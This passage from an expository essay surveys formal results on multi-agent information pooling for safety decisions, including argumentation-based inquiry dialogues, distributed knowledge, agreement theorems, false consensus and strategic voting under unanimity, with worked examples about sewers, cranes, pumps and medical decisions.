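The second step brings out private facts. In one of Black and Hunter's examples, a surgeon's agent must decide whether a patient with breast pain needs a mammogram. They warn readers not to rely on the medicine in the example. The patient's agent knows that the pain does not follow her menstrual cycle, which supports the mammogram. It also knows that she is pregnant. Once the argument for the mammogram has been made, the surgeon's agent opens an inquiry into its rule about pregnancy, which makes "pregnant" an open question. The patient's agent then has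 to state that she is pregnant, and the argument for the mammogram is defeated.

### A chain split between two agents

Suppose a factory wants to release waste into a sewer, and the agents of the factory and the treatment plant must find out whether this would endanger anyone. In this hypothetical case, each agent holds half of the chain:

| Belief | Holder |
|---|---|
| a: the waste is acidic today | Factory |
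| a → m: acidic waste will mix with sulphide in the sewer | Plant |
| m → g: acid mixed with sulphide gives off toxic gas | Factory |
| g → d: toxic gas would endanger a crew working in the sewer | Plant |

On its own, the factory's agent can conclude only that the waste is acidic, and the plant's agent can conclude nothing.

The plant's agent opens an inquiry into g → d, so g and d become open questions. The factory's agent has no argument for either, but it has a rule that leads to g, so it opens an inquiry into m → g. The plant's agent then opens an inquiry into a → m, so a becomes an open question. The factory's agent asserts that the waste is acidic.

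The plant's agent can now combine that fact with its own rule and assert an argument for m. After both agents close the innermost inquiry, the factory's agent asserts an argument for g. Both agents then close the next inquiry. The plant's agent asserts an argument for d, and they close the last inquiry. The dialogue takes 13 moves: three to open, four to assert and six to close.

The factory's agent only had to answer a question about acid when it came up, and did not need to realise that acid could endanger a sewer crew. Provided that somebody holds each rule, this largely removes the risk that a participant will fail to notice that a fact matters, which was a weakness of ProCLAIM.

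### The theorems

Let K₁ and K₂ be the two agents' beliefs, K the union of both, and R the public record when the dialogue ends. For an argument inquiry whose store of open questions is Q, Black and Hunter prove that

{arguments from R with conclusions in Q} = {arguments from K with conclusions in Q}.

The inquiry is sound because every argument on the left is also on the right, and complete because the converse also holds.

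For a warrant inquiry with root argument r, let T(r, X) be the tree of objections and replies that a reasoner could build from the beliefs in X. The result is

T(r, R) = T(r, K).

The agents therefore accept the root argument exactly when a single agent with all their beliefs would accept it.

An argument inquiry is provably sound. Agents assert only arguments they can build from their own beliefs and the public record, so everything that enters the record was in K from the start.

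The proof of completeness starts with any argument that K supports for an open question. If the argument is a single fact, the agent that holds the fact must assert it before closing. If the argument ends with a rule, the agent that holds the rule must open an inquiry into it, which turns the rule's conditions into open questions. The same reasoning then applies to each condition, down to the facts. The dialogue ends because the agents have finitely many beliefs and may not repeat a move.

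In a warrant inquiry, soundness also depends on the agents disclosing everything relevant. An argument that stands on the public record might fall if one more objection were added. The two trees must therefore be equal, because the proof has to show that no objection is missing.

Black and Hunter prove their results for any division of beliefs among the agents. They mention an earlier system, based on the same logic, whose completeness result required that, for each argument, at least one agent hold all of it. That earlier result would not cover the sewer case.

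The completeness theorem for warrant inquiries covers only the first argument asserted for the topic. Suppose the topic is "the lung is usable", and the patient's hospital has a supporting X-ray report. The donor's hospital has better evidence that the X-ray is of somebody else, and a good CT scan of the right donor. If the donor's hospital opens the inquiry, the patient's hospital asserts the X-ray argument, which becomes the root, and the donor's hospital defeats it. The CT argument would not change that tree, so the rules do not allow the donor's hospital to assert it. The inquiry ends without a standing argument, although the pooled beliefs contain one. If the patient's hospital opens the inquiry instead, the CT argument comes first and stands.

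This only wastes a good lung, but if the topic were "the lung is dangerous", the same gap could leave a danger undetected. Designers could close the gap by building a tree for every argument for the topic. They would also need to distinguish "no standing argument that this is dangerous" from "this is safe", since the agents may know very little.

### What each assumption does

| Assumption | What depends on it | What can happen without it |
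|---|---|---|
| Agents assert only what they believe or find on the record | The record stays within the pooled beliefs | The factory invents a treatment that neutralised the acid |
| Agents assert and open everything they can before closing | Every relevant argument and objection comes out | The factory keeps quiet about the acid |
| Beliefs are finite and agents do not repeat moves | The dialogue ends | The agents repeat the same points indefinitely |
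| Beliefs stay fixed | The record matches what the agents believe at the end | The factory tests the waste again halfway through |

If an agent withholds a fact in an argument inquiry, the agents may miss an argument, but the pooled beliefs still support every argument they do find. Withholding does more damage in a warrant inquiry. If the patient's agent keeps the pregnancy private, the inquiry accepts an argument for the mammogram that it should reject, so it is not sound. The agent might have an honest reason for withholding, such as the patient's request for privacy.

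Suppose nobody knows the rule that acid and sulphide give off toxic gas. The plant's agent asks about gas, the factory's agent has nothing to say, and both close the dialogue. The theorem still holds, since the pooled beliefs do not support the conclusion that there is a danger either. But the fact that the waste is acidic also stays private, because no question led to it. A person who heard that fact might have become worried or looked it up, even without knowing the rule. Agents that share only what known rules make relevant lose this chance to discover the danger.

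**Beliefs that change.** Suppose the factory's agent learns that the waste is acidic only after the agents have closed the inquiry into a → m. That inquiry was the only one in which "acidic" was an open question, and the agents are not allowed to reopen it. The plant's agent also never put its rule on the public record, because it used the rule only to ask a question. The agents therefore fail to identify the danger, although their pooled beliefs now support that conclusion.

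*Towards a Richer Model of Deliberation Dialogue*, by Walton, Toniolo and Norman, objects to a well-known model of deliberation on similar grounds. That model lets participants add new facts only at an early stage, before they compare proposals. The paper gives the example of a man who follows every step in a printer's troubleshooting guide without success. Under that model, a software agent acting for him could not record that the steps had failed, so it would keep proposing them. Walton, Toniolo and Norman suggest a "disclose" move that lets participants add facts while they are still arguing.

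The theorems cover only finished dialogues, so they don't apply when time runs out early. In the 17-move mammogram dialogue, the argument for the mammogram appears at move 7, and the argument from pregnancy defeats it at move 13. If the dialogue stopped between those moves, the public record would support the wrong decision.

Dialogues can also get very long. If a conclusion depends on ten steps and each step has two alternative grounds, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different arguments for it, and under the exhaustive strategy the agents assert all of them. Black's thesis describes a second strategy that is also sound and complete but in many cases avoids some of the redundant arguments. Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka limit the computation by restricting the agents' knowledge to a kind of rule system that a computer can query in polynomial time (the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the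 system's size).

### Why a complete inquiry can still reach a false conclusion

The theorems do nothing to correct pooled beliefs that are false, such as the results from a laboratory that mixed up two samples.

The preference levels can be wrong too. In the mammogram example, the rule in favour of the mammogram has level 3 and the patient's pregnancy has level 2, so the pregnancy argument wins. If the rule had level 1 instead, the argument for the mammogram would be more trusted and would stand. The theorem holds in both cases, so it cannot help determine which levels are right.

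Black and Hunter also question whether pooling is always the right standard. They suggest that when a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, the ideal result might be whatever the consultant would conclude without the student's beliefs. This seems right for the student's opinions about medicine, but less so for what the student saw on the ward that morning, which the consultant may not know.

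### Distributed knowledge

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, has a related idea that does guarantee truth. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation that the agent cannot rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of a statement if it is true in every situation that none of its members can rule out. If Pᵢ is the set of situations that agent i cannot rule out, then the group has distributed knowledge of φ when

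φ is true throughout P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

A group's distributed knowledge is what its members would know if they combined everything they know. It is always true, because nobody with knowledge in this sense has ruled out the real situation. Combined beliefs can be false, and if they conflict, there may be no situation that fits them all. Every statement then follows trivially, including both "safe" and "unsafe". Black and Hunter avoid this by requiring the beliefs in an argument to be consistent with one another.

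But a group may be unable to turn its distributed knowledge into something that its members know. Suppose two technicians at opposite ends of a pipe each see only the lamp at their own end, which is red or green. Opening the pipe is safe exactly when the lamps match. Both lamps are red. The first technician cannot rule out red–red or red–green, and the second cannot rule out red–red or green–red. Only red–red fits what both technicians see, so the group has distributed knowledge that the pipe is safe to open.

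Now suppose their software lets them send only statements built from "the pipe is safe to open", "technician 1 knows that", "technician 2 knows that", "not", "and" and "or". The first technician can say that he does not know whether the pipe is safe, but this is true whatever the lamps show. Swapping the two colours throughout changes nothing that this language can describe, so whatever is true in red–red is also true in green–green, and likewise for red–green and green–red. Any statement he knows is true in red–red and red–green, and therefore in all four situations, so sending it does not help. The same applies to the second technician. No number of these messages would let them learn that the pipe is safe, but if the software added the word "red", one message would be enough.

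Wiebe van der Hoek, Bernd van Linder and John-Jules Meyer studied this gap in *Group knowledge is not always distributed (neither is it always implicit)* (1999). The gap matters for any protocol with fixed templates, since participants can disclose only what the templates have room for. People can also know things they cannot put into words. A nurse may recognise that a patient looks worse than yesterday without being able to say which signs she noticed. The pooled decision takes account of this information, so honest participants who say everything they can may still reach a worse decision.

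Another kind of distributed knowledge becomes false when someone discloses it. For example, "The pipe is blocked and you don't know it" stops being true as soon as somebody tells you. This limit is harmless for safety, since the listener still learns that the pipe is blocked.

### From questions of fact to choices of action

Black and Hunter's agents settle what is true but do not choose what to do. Elizabeth Black and Katie Atkinson designed a system that does both. *An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion*, by Riley, Atkinson and colleagues, extends that system and implements it as working software.

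One agent starts a dialogue about how to achieve a goal. Before anyone argues for an action, each agent opens an inquiry into the facts it uses to describe the current situation. The agents then argue that an action would lead from this situation to a new one that achieves the goal and serves some value, such as safety or economy, better or worse. Other agents can challenge these arguments with critical questions, for example by pointing to a side effect. The original system handled three of the 17 critical questions for this kind of argument, and Riley and colleagues added the others that apply.

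Once every agent in turn has moved to close the dialogue, the software compares the arguments. An objection defeats an argument only if the value behind the objection ranks at least as high as the one behind the argument. Two groups with the same information can therefore choose different actions because they rank safety and economy differently. If several actions survive, the agent that started the dialogue picks one. A group that has pooled its facts must also agree on how to rank its values before it can settle on an action.

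The agents may also describe the world in different terms. Riley and colleagues treat two descriptions as the same situation if they agree on every proposition that both agents use. This rule lets agents with different vocabularies argue with each other, but it leaves out any fact that one of them cannot express. If one hospital's agent has a term for a rare infection and the other's does not, the comparison ignores the infection, even if it is the most important fact in the case.

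The comparison works only if each assertion lists every proposition that the agent holds true or false in the situation. Riley and colleagues accept this requirement because they designed the system for a closed group of cooperating agents with no privacy concerns. Listing everything loses an advantage of Black and Hunter's selective search.

Walton and colleagues argue that sharing everything is infeasible in realistic cases, because participants don't know beforehand what will be relevant and rules may forbid them to share it, as when an aid organisation works with a military coalition. Black and Hunter's open questions address the first problem well, since the agents discover what is relevant as they go, but they don't address the second. An aid organisation that must not reveal where its staff are cannot follow the exhaustive strategy, so the theorems do not apply to it.

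Walton and colleagues also object that several deliberation models, including Black and Atkinson's, give all the agents complete shared knowledge of the circumstances. This seems too harsh on Black and Atkinson, whose agents start with different knowledge and hold an inquiry into the facts before deliberating. Facts that arrive after the inquiry could still cause the same trouble as in the sewer case. Walton and colleagues conclude from tests of their own system that when information keeps coming in, sharing it during the dialogue is essential for better outcomes.

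Eric Kok and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the Benefits of Structured Argumentation in Multi-Agent Deliberation Dialogues*, ran simulations comparing software agents that argued about proposals with agents that did not, and reported an advantage for arguing. Walton and colleagues classify Kok's model as one in which the agents share an understanding of the problem and debate which solution best fits their preferences. If that is right, the simulations are better evidence that arguments help agents reconcile their preferences than that arguments bring out private facts.

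### An inquiry game for medical experts

*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents a protocol designed for people as well as software. Its 14 requirements come from 14 medical articles about communication, mostly in cancer conferences, where specialists meet to decide on diagnosis and treatment. They include stating the patient's history, raising critical concerns and giving everyone an equal chance to take part.

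In their game, the first speaker sets out the patient's history, a diagnosis, recommendations and any concerns. The others can add facts, offer a different diagnosis, or ask the speaker to explain, justify or clarify a statement. A participant who gets such a request must answer it before replying to anything else. The designers left out an "I disagree" move because they want people to ask for reasons instead of reaching a deadlock. A participant whose point has had no reply can send a prompt, and the discussion ends only when everyone agrees to end it.

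Unlike Black and Hunter's system, the game has no strategy that makes participants say what they know. It also counts any statement that nobody challenges as agreed. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that an unassertive participant could therefore be committed to something that contradicts what she knows. In one of their examples, an expert explains why a blood test is unnecessary but never formally questions it, so the test stays on the list of agreed recommendations. The same rule could do more harm if a junior doctor had doubts about a dangerous drug but didn't challenge it. Shaheen and colleagues leave formal guarantees, including that the dialogue always ends, and protection against uncooperative participants to future work.

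The researchers tried a web version of the game with six final-year medical students in Barcelona, in two groups of three. Each group had 30 minutes to agree on a diagnosis and advice for an anonymous patient with a thyroid disorder. The students sat in the same room but could communicate only through the software. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each group for 11 to 20 minutes about how useful and usable the game was.

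The students were mostly positive. They said they had learned from one another, and one liked that the software asked for clarification, because doctors may not ask each other so directly. Half found a request to "justify" something too aggressive, and half wanted a way to agree only in part. One said that you could forget an idea while waiting for your turn, which is a worrying flaw in a tool for bringing out private information.

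The researchers had split the patient's history among the students in the first group to see whether they would share it. One student reported that a partner had different values for a thyroid hormone test, so at least some of the split information came out. But the first group found the split unnatural, because in practice someone presents the whole history at the start. In the second group, the researchers gave the whole history to the first speaker. No disagreements arose in either group, so the study did not test how the game resolves them. Shaheen and colleagues conclude that the game meets the needs of medical experts, but interviews with six students are limited evidence for that conclusion. They did not report how many of the split facts the first group disclosed, or whether either group got the diagnosis right.

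## Proofs about participants who share only probability estimates

Participants who cannot give their reasons, because the facts are confidential or time is short, can still share their estimate of the probability that an action is safe. For example, an aid organisation that must not reveal where its staff are could tell its military partners that it thinks a route is 60% likely to be safe. How much the partners learn depends on what they can infer about the evidence behind the estimate.

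### Inferring evidence from a number

Suppose Anna and Ben each run one test on a repaired crane, starting from even odds that it is safe. A favourable result triples the odds and an unfavourable one divides them by three. The tests are independent given the crane's true condition. Both results are favourable, but neither tester has seen the other's.

Anna announces 75%, which is odds of three to one. Ben knows that she would have said 25% if her test had gone badly, so he infers that it went well and adds his own result:

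1 × 3 × 3 = 9,

which is odds of nine to one, or 90%. When he announces 90%, Anna infers his result and moves to 90% too. A reasoner with both results would say the same, so the two numbers have pooled everything that matters. Anna and Ben both believed 75% before they spoke, so if they had compared notes and stopped there, they would have agreed on a figure that was too low.

The same reasoning helps the three clinicians from earlier, who all knew two reassuring facts and each held a different worrying fact. The shared facts alone give odds of nine to one, or 90%. When the first clinician says 75%, the others can infer from her lower estimate that she holds a worrying fact. The second divides the odds by three for each worrying fact, the first clinician's and her own, to get 9 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 = 1, and says 50%. The third divides by three again and says 25%, which is the pooled estimate.

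But suppose the clinicians don't realise that they all know the same reassuring facts. The next to speak hears 75%, assumes that her colleague started from even odds, and takes the number as good news. She multiplies her own odds of 3 to 1 by 3 and says 90%. The last clinician reasons the same way, reaches odds of 27 to 1 and says 96%. The operation still has only a 25% chance of being safe. So an announcement of 75% can be good or bad news, depending on where the listener thinks the speaker started.

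### The agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two people's estimates of the same probability must be equal if three conditions hold. The two people must have a common prior, meaning that they would have given the same probability to every possible situation before they received any private information. They must update by Bayes' rule, as Ben did. Their estimates must also be common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

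The proof is short. Let M be the set of situations that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. Anna's private information divides M into groups of situations that she can tell apart. If it is common knowledge that her estimate is x, then it is x in every one of those groups, so it is also x on average:

Pr(safe | M) = x.

Ben's information divides M differently, but if his estimate is y, the same argument gives Pr(safe | M) = y, so x = y. The shared estimate is the probability that an outsider who knew only M would assign. The proof allows that outsider to know less than Anna and Ben know together.

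People rarely start with common knowledge of each other's estimates, but they can reach it by talking. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that if each person's information distinguishes only finitely many possibilities, two people who take turns announcing honest, updated estimates will eventually agree. Each announcement rules out the situations in which the speaker would have said something else, and there are only finitely many to rule out. They also showed that, for any number n, there are cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and then agree on the next.

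People can also state the same estimate before they have finished learning from each other. The table below adapts a construction from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's *Rational Dialogues* (2023), scaled up to 80 equally likely cases. In it, an inspector sees a gauge and an operator sees a logbook.

| | Logbook X | Logbook Y | Logbook Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge 1 | 9 safe, 3 unsafe | None | 24 unsafe |
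| Gauge 2 | None | 3 safe | 9 unsafe |
| Gauge 3 | 24 unsafe | 8 safe | None |

Suppose the gauge shows 1 and the logbook shows X. The inspector says 25%, as he would for any gauge reading. The operator also says 25%, but she would have said 100% if she had seen Y and 0% if she had seen Z, so the inspector can tell that she saw X. That leaves 12 cases, 9 of them safe, so he says 75%. She infers his reading and agrees. If they had stopped when their estimates first matched, they would have recorded 25%.

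Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that two perfectly rational people could produce any finite series of estimates, unless one of them says 0% or 100% and the other does not immediately agree. An auditor who has only the numbers from a meeting can therefore tell very little about whether the participants reasoned well.

### Agreement that pools nothing

Suppose a pump and its controller can each use metric or imperial units, and the system is safe only if the two settings match. One team sees the pump's setting and another sees the controller's. Each setting is equally likely to be metric or imperial, independently of the other.

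Each team says 50%, whichever setting it sees. They agree at once, and further rounds change nothing because neither number depends on what the team saw. Yet together the teams know for certain whether the system is safe. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use the name "false consensus" for this kind of agreement. In the earlier case of the two technicians and their lamps, the software had no word for the colours. Here the teams have the words but report only a number. (A complete inquiry dialogue, in the sense of the previous section, would bring out both settings.)

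Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such failures are rare, in that the two people reach the pooled estimate in one step with probability 1. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the discussion site LessWrong explains why with dice. Two people who each roll a fair die in secret learn nothing from each other's estimates of whether the rolls match, but if the dice are slightly uneven, each estimate reveals the roll. The same is true of the pump if each component has a 51% chance of being metric. A team that sees "metric" then says 51% and a team that sees "imperial" says 49%, so the other team can work out the setting and know the answer for certain.

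A real safety team can take little reassurance from this result, because it depends on exact numbers. A listener who rounds 51% to 50% learns nothing. A listener who thinks the chance of a metric setting was 49% will infer from "51%" that the setting is imperial and become certain of the wrong answer. People who give estimates to the nearest 10% will face the pump problem in many cases that are not exact ties.

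It also weakens the case for using estimates to protect privacy, because an estimate precise enough to pool someone's information may also reveal it.

False consensus can also be partial. Suppose the crane has two test reports on file, both favourable, and Anna and Ben have each read one at random. Each knows which report they read but not which one the other read. If they read the same report, the pooled estimate is 75%, and if they read different ones, it is 90%. Ben can infer that Anna's report was favourable, but must allow an even chance that it was his own, so the likelihoods of what they have seen are

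safe: ½ × 3/4 + ½ × (3/4)² = 0.656

unsafe: ½ × 1/4 + ½ × (1/4)² = 0.156.

The odds are about 4.2 to one, so they settle on 81%, which is wrong in both cases. Anna could correct the estimate by saying which report she had read. The LessWrong review has a similar example with a biased coin.

### How many messages agreement takes

An exchange that always ends could still take far too long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, set a limit on its length. If two people take turns announcing their estimates, then after at most

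1/(δε²)

messages their estimates differ by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. To agree within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, they need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 messages. That is a lot for a meeting but very few for software, and it is a ceiling, since Anna and Ben needed only two.

The limit on the number of messages does not depend on how much the participants know. Two hospitals with thousand-page files have the same limit as two with one-page files. Aaronson proves this by tracking the average of the squared estimate over all the situations in the prior. As participants learn more, their estimates move towards 0 or 1, and this average rises. Until they agree, each message raises it by more than δε². The average can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

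Participants can replace their estimates with "high", "medium" or "low", relative to the estimate of an outsider who has heard the whole conversation. The limit then has the same form, although the constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. But coarse messages can lose the information that matters. With ε set to 0.1, a participant says "medium" unless their estimate differs from the outsider's by more than 2.5 percentage points. The two teams with the 51% pump would both say "medium" and never find out whether their settings matched.

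Aaronson said explicitly that he cared only about how long the participants take to agree. The pump teams meet this standard before anyone speaks. He also computes the probability 1 − δ from the prior, so he guarantees only that the participants expect to agree. If their prior is badly wrong, they may fail to agree much more often than they expected.

Measuring agreement in percentage points can also mislead when the event is a catastrophe. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives the example of two people who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻². Their estimates differ by less than one percentage point, but one is 100 million times the other. The paper extends Aaronson's result to other measures of disagreement, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which a gap like this is large.

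### When agreement implies accuracy

Anna and Ben pooled their information by exchanging probability estimates, and the pump teams did not. Kong and Schoenebeck explain the difference by measuring the value of each person's information in bits. Learning whether something is safe is worth one bit if the odds were even beforehand.

| Case | One person's information alone | The other's alone | Both together |
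|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent crane tests | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Pump and controller settings | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The crane tests are substitutes because each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The settings are complements because each is useless alone but settles the question when combined with the other. Kong and Schoenebeck count pieces of private information as substitutes if they are independent given the true answer, as the crane tests are.

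With substitutes, the value of everybody's information together is never more than the sum of its separate values. Suppose n people have talked until nobody's remaining private information is worth more than ε bits by itself. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that

information not yet pooled ≤ nε.

If three clinicians each have at most 0.01 bits left to contribute, the group is missing at most 0.03 bits. This applies to any protocol in which the participants speak in turn. If they announce exact estimates, everyone reaches the pooled estimate within one round.

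Frongillo and colleagues prove a similar result for two people, using a condition they call rectangle substitutes. Learning Anna's information must improve a prediction by no more when you already have Ben's than when you don't. This must hold at the start and also after any partial disclosure that narrows down what each of them might have seen. Write a and b for the two final estimates and p for the pooled estimate. If the condition holds, then

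if ¼ × average of (a − b)² ≤ ε, then average of (p − a)² ≤ 10 ε^(1/3),

and likewise for b.

Because of the cube root, the bound is useful only when the two people agree very closely. To guarantee a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, the right-hand side must be 0.01, so ε must be one in a billion. The two people would have to agree to within roughly 0.006 percentage points. If their estimates typically differ by six points, the right-hand side is about 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Since this is a worst-case bound, people may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not justify relying on an estimate just because everyone is within a few points of it.

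If the condition fails by at most δ on average, Frongillo and colleagues can still limit the average squared error to 10 ε^(1/3) + δ. For the pump, learning one setting cuts the average squared error by ¼ if you know the other setting and by nothing if you don't, so δ is at least ¼. The teams' squared error is also ¼, because they say 50% when the answer is either 0% or 100%.

Whether a safety question involves substitutes depends on how the danger arises. Two tests of the same weld are probably substitutes, at least roughly. But many of the dangers described so far come from combinations, such as acid with sulphide or penicillin with an allergy, and in those cases the private facts are closer to complements.

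Complements do not always lead to false consensus. Suppose the factory's waste is acidic one day in ten, the sewer independently contains sulphide one day in ten, and only the combination is dangerous. On acidic days the factory reports a 90% chance that releasing the waste is safe, and on other days it reports 100%. A plant operator who knows there is sulphide hears "90%", infers that the waste is acidic, and stops the discharge. The operator can infer this because the factory reports 90% only when the waste is acidic. If the factory would also report 90% for a solvent that is dangerous only in a hot pipe, the operator cannot tell whether the sulphide matters.

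### Dropping the perfect reasoners

All these theorems assume that participants share a prior, reason perfectly from it, and know how each other's estimates depend on what each has seen. Ben, for example, had to know that Anna would say 75% after a good test and 25% after a bad one. Aaronson notes that without this knowledge the messages are useless, because nobody can tell what to infer from them.

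The assumption of a common prior is hard to defend even for rational people. One defence is that two people who differ only in their experiences should differ only in what those experiences taught them. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, a philosophical paper, objects that this kind of defence shows at most that rational people update from a common prior, not that they know what it is. The clinicians who went from 75% to 96% illustrate the danger of not knowing the prior, since each updated correctly from a mistaken view of where the others had started.

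The calculations also take too long to be practical, as Aaronson concedes. He designed a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate perfect reasoners, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For agreement within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion.

More recent work tries to prove similar results for realistic agents. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) draws on calibration research as well as Aaronson's theorem. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases she gives a 70% chance of being safe turn out to be safe. Her colleagues can check this by comparing her past forecasts with the outcomes, but nobody can inspect her prior.

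*Collaborative Prediction* (2025), by Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and colleagues, moves from agreement to accuracy. Two parties see different features of the same case, make predictions and revise them over a few rounds, using computationally efficient protocols. One version makes no assumption about how the cases arise, so an adversary could choose them. A simpler version assumes the cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

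The paper replaces the substitutes condition with more general "weak-learning" conditions. In machine learning, a weak learner is a method that does at least slightly better than a trivial guess. This distinguishes the two examples, since each crane test alone does better than guessing 50%, while neither the pump's setting nor the controller's does.

*Collaborative Prediction* also contains a theorem about perfect reasoners that needs no assumption about the prior. Once they agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear function of both parties' features, which is a weighted sum plus a constant. In the crane example, score a favourable test as +1 and an unfavourable one as −1. The best linear function is

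0.5 + 0.2 × (Anna's score + Ben's score),

which gives 90%, 50% or 10%, exactly the pooled estimates. For the pump and controller, the best linear function is 50% whatever the settings are, because only the combination matters. The theorem therefore holds in the pump case too, but it guarantees nothing better than the estimate the teams already had.

Dropping the assumption about the prior weakens the result, because the linear benchmark captures evidence whose effects add up but misses dangers that arise only from combinations. In the version without assumptions about the cases, accuracy is also measured over a long run of predictions, so it suits a hospital network that assesses hundreds of organs a year better than a team deciding on one unusual operation.

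### Safety polls that ask for confidence without reasons

In a safety poll, each member of a group estimates how likely an action is to be safe, usually at the same time, and the estimates are averaged. The average is 75% in both the crane and three-clinician examples, but the pooled estimate is 90% for the crane and 25% for the clinicians. The average can therefore be too low or too high, even when the answers look identical.

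A coordinator can do better by multiplying. If O₀ is the odds that the shared information gives, and O₁, …, Oₙ are the odds that the members report, then

pooled odds = O₀ × (O₁/O₀) × … × (Oₙ/O₀),

provided the private evidence is independent given the true answer. For Anna and Ben this gives 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. For the clinicians it gives 9 × (1/3)³ = 1/3. Both are right. But if Anna and Ben had read the same report, the formula would still give 90% when the right answer was 75%. To use it safely, the coordinator has to know what the members share and whether their private evidence overlaps, so the poll must ask for at least some of the reasons.

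Several rounds of polling would help ideal reasoners, because each round lets them infer more, but people may not manage these inferences. The LessWrong review points out that someone who hears a colleague's estimate change to 70% may have no idea what the colleague must have seen. It concludes that for humans, sharing the observations themselves is key to reaching agreement. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually respond to one another's estimates.

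A poll is more useful for finding disagreement than for showing that a group has finished. If honest estimates still differ after several rounds, someone may have information they haven't shared, the members may have started from different assumptions, or someone may have reasoned badly. Each is a good reason to stop exchanging numbers and ask for explanations. Agreement is weaker evidence that the group has finished, since the pump teams agreed from the beginning.

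A poll could also ask what each member would most like to know from the others. Each pump team would ask for the other component's setting, and the two answers would solve the problem. But as with ProCLAIM's requests for missing facts, someone must first recognize which fact matters.

Asking only for numbers also makes it easier to mislead the group. Others could check a patient's file to verify a hospital's claim that he has no allergies, but the file wouldn't show that a hospital that wants a lung said 90% when it believed 70%.

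## Proofs about participants who may gain by staying silent

The theorems about inquiry dialogues and exchanging estimates assume honest participants, so they do not cover a hospital that hides or misreports information to get a lung. Economists and computer scientists have studied which rules give participants a reason to be honest.

### Why people who fear accidents may still withhold

Members of a group can all want to avoid accidents and still weigh delay against harm differently. Suppose an engineer thinks that an accident is c times as bad as needlessly stopping a safe operation. If the chance of an accident is p, she should approve the operation when

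p × c < 1 − p, which means p < 1/(1 + c).

If c is 9, her limit is 10%. A colleague who sets c at 4 has a limit of 20%. Suppose everyone else puts the risk at 5%, but the colleague privately knows a fact that would raise their estimate to 15%. He thinks the operation should go ahead anyway, and he expects her to stop it if he mentions the fact.

Reputation can also keep people quiet, for example when the fact shows that a surgeon missed something last month. Other members represent an organisation. A factory's representative may care about the sewer crew, but he also answers to a manager who wants the waste gone.

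Members who share all their facts can still disagree about limits, so their decision depends on which limit the group adopts. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) avoid this problem by counting a choice as a mistake if the same members, under the same voting rule, would have chosen differently had all private information been shared.

### A veto without discussion

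Most of this theory is about juries, but it carries over easily to safety committees. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, any juror can veto a conviction, just as any committee member can veto an action that needs everyone's agreement. Approving an unsafe operation corresponds to convicting an innocent person.

In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that such a veto can make wrongful convictions more likely. In their model, jurors vote without talking to each other. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so a strategic juror votes as if they do. If the others vote according to their evidence, they must all have seen signs of guilt, so her one sign of innocence counts for little.

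In a hypothetical example, twelve inspectors start from even odds that an operation is safe. Each runs an independent test that is right 75% of the time, and all of them want to approve if the operation is more likely safe than not. An inspector with a bad result knows that her veto matters only if the other eleven approve. If they vote according to their test results, there would then be eleven good results and one bad, which puts the odds at 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) to one in favour of safety, so she approves.

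If everyone reasoned this way, though, the votes would carry no information and she would have no reason to trust them. The solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing her own. In the equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy and votes still depend on the evidence, an inspector with a good result always approves. One with a bad result approves with a probability σ that leaves her indifferent:

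(1/3) × [(3 + σ)/(1 + 3σ)]¹¹ = 1.

The 1/3 is the effect of her own bad result on the odds, and the term in square brackets is the effect of one colleague's approval. The solution is σ ≈ 0.82, so inspectors ignore most of their bad results.

| Rule for twelve inspectors | Unsafe operations approved | Safe operations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a veto and votes on her own test | Almost none | 97% |
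| Everyone has a veto and votes strategically | 17% | 43% |
| Seven votes are enough to approve | 1.4% | 5% |

If each of the twelve inspectors had a veto and voted honestly, they would refuse nearly every operation, so they vote strategically instead. They then approve more unsafe operations and refuse more safe ones than they would under the seven-vote rule, where honest voting is an equilibrium. Under a veto, strategic voting by three inspectors approves 11% of unsafe operations, and this figure rises towards 19% as the committee grows.

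These figures depend on how sure the inspectors want to be. If they require a 90% chance of safety, twelve strategic inspectors with vetoes approve only 0.6% of unsafe operations, but they refuse 77% of safe ones. Requiring eight votes still gives lower error rates, 0.3% and 16%. With three inspectors, the 90% standard removes the problem, because two good results and one bad leave only a 75% chance of safety, so the inspector with the bad result is right to use her veto.

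The problem also disappears when the evidence is conclusive. A doctor who has read that the patient is allergic to penicillin will not decide that he isn't just because her colleagues approve it. The result is therefore mainly a reason to worry about large committees whose members each hold weak evidence.

It also leaves out discussion. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, reports that Feddersen later studied how different voting rules affect people's incentives to talk.

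### Talking before the vote

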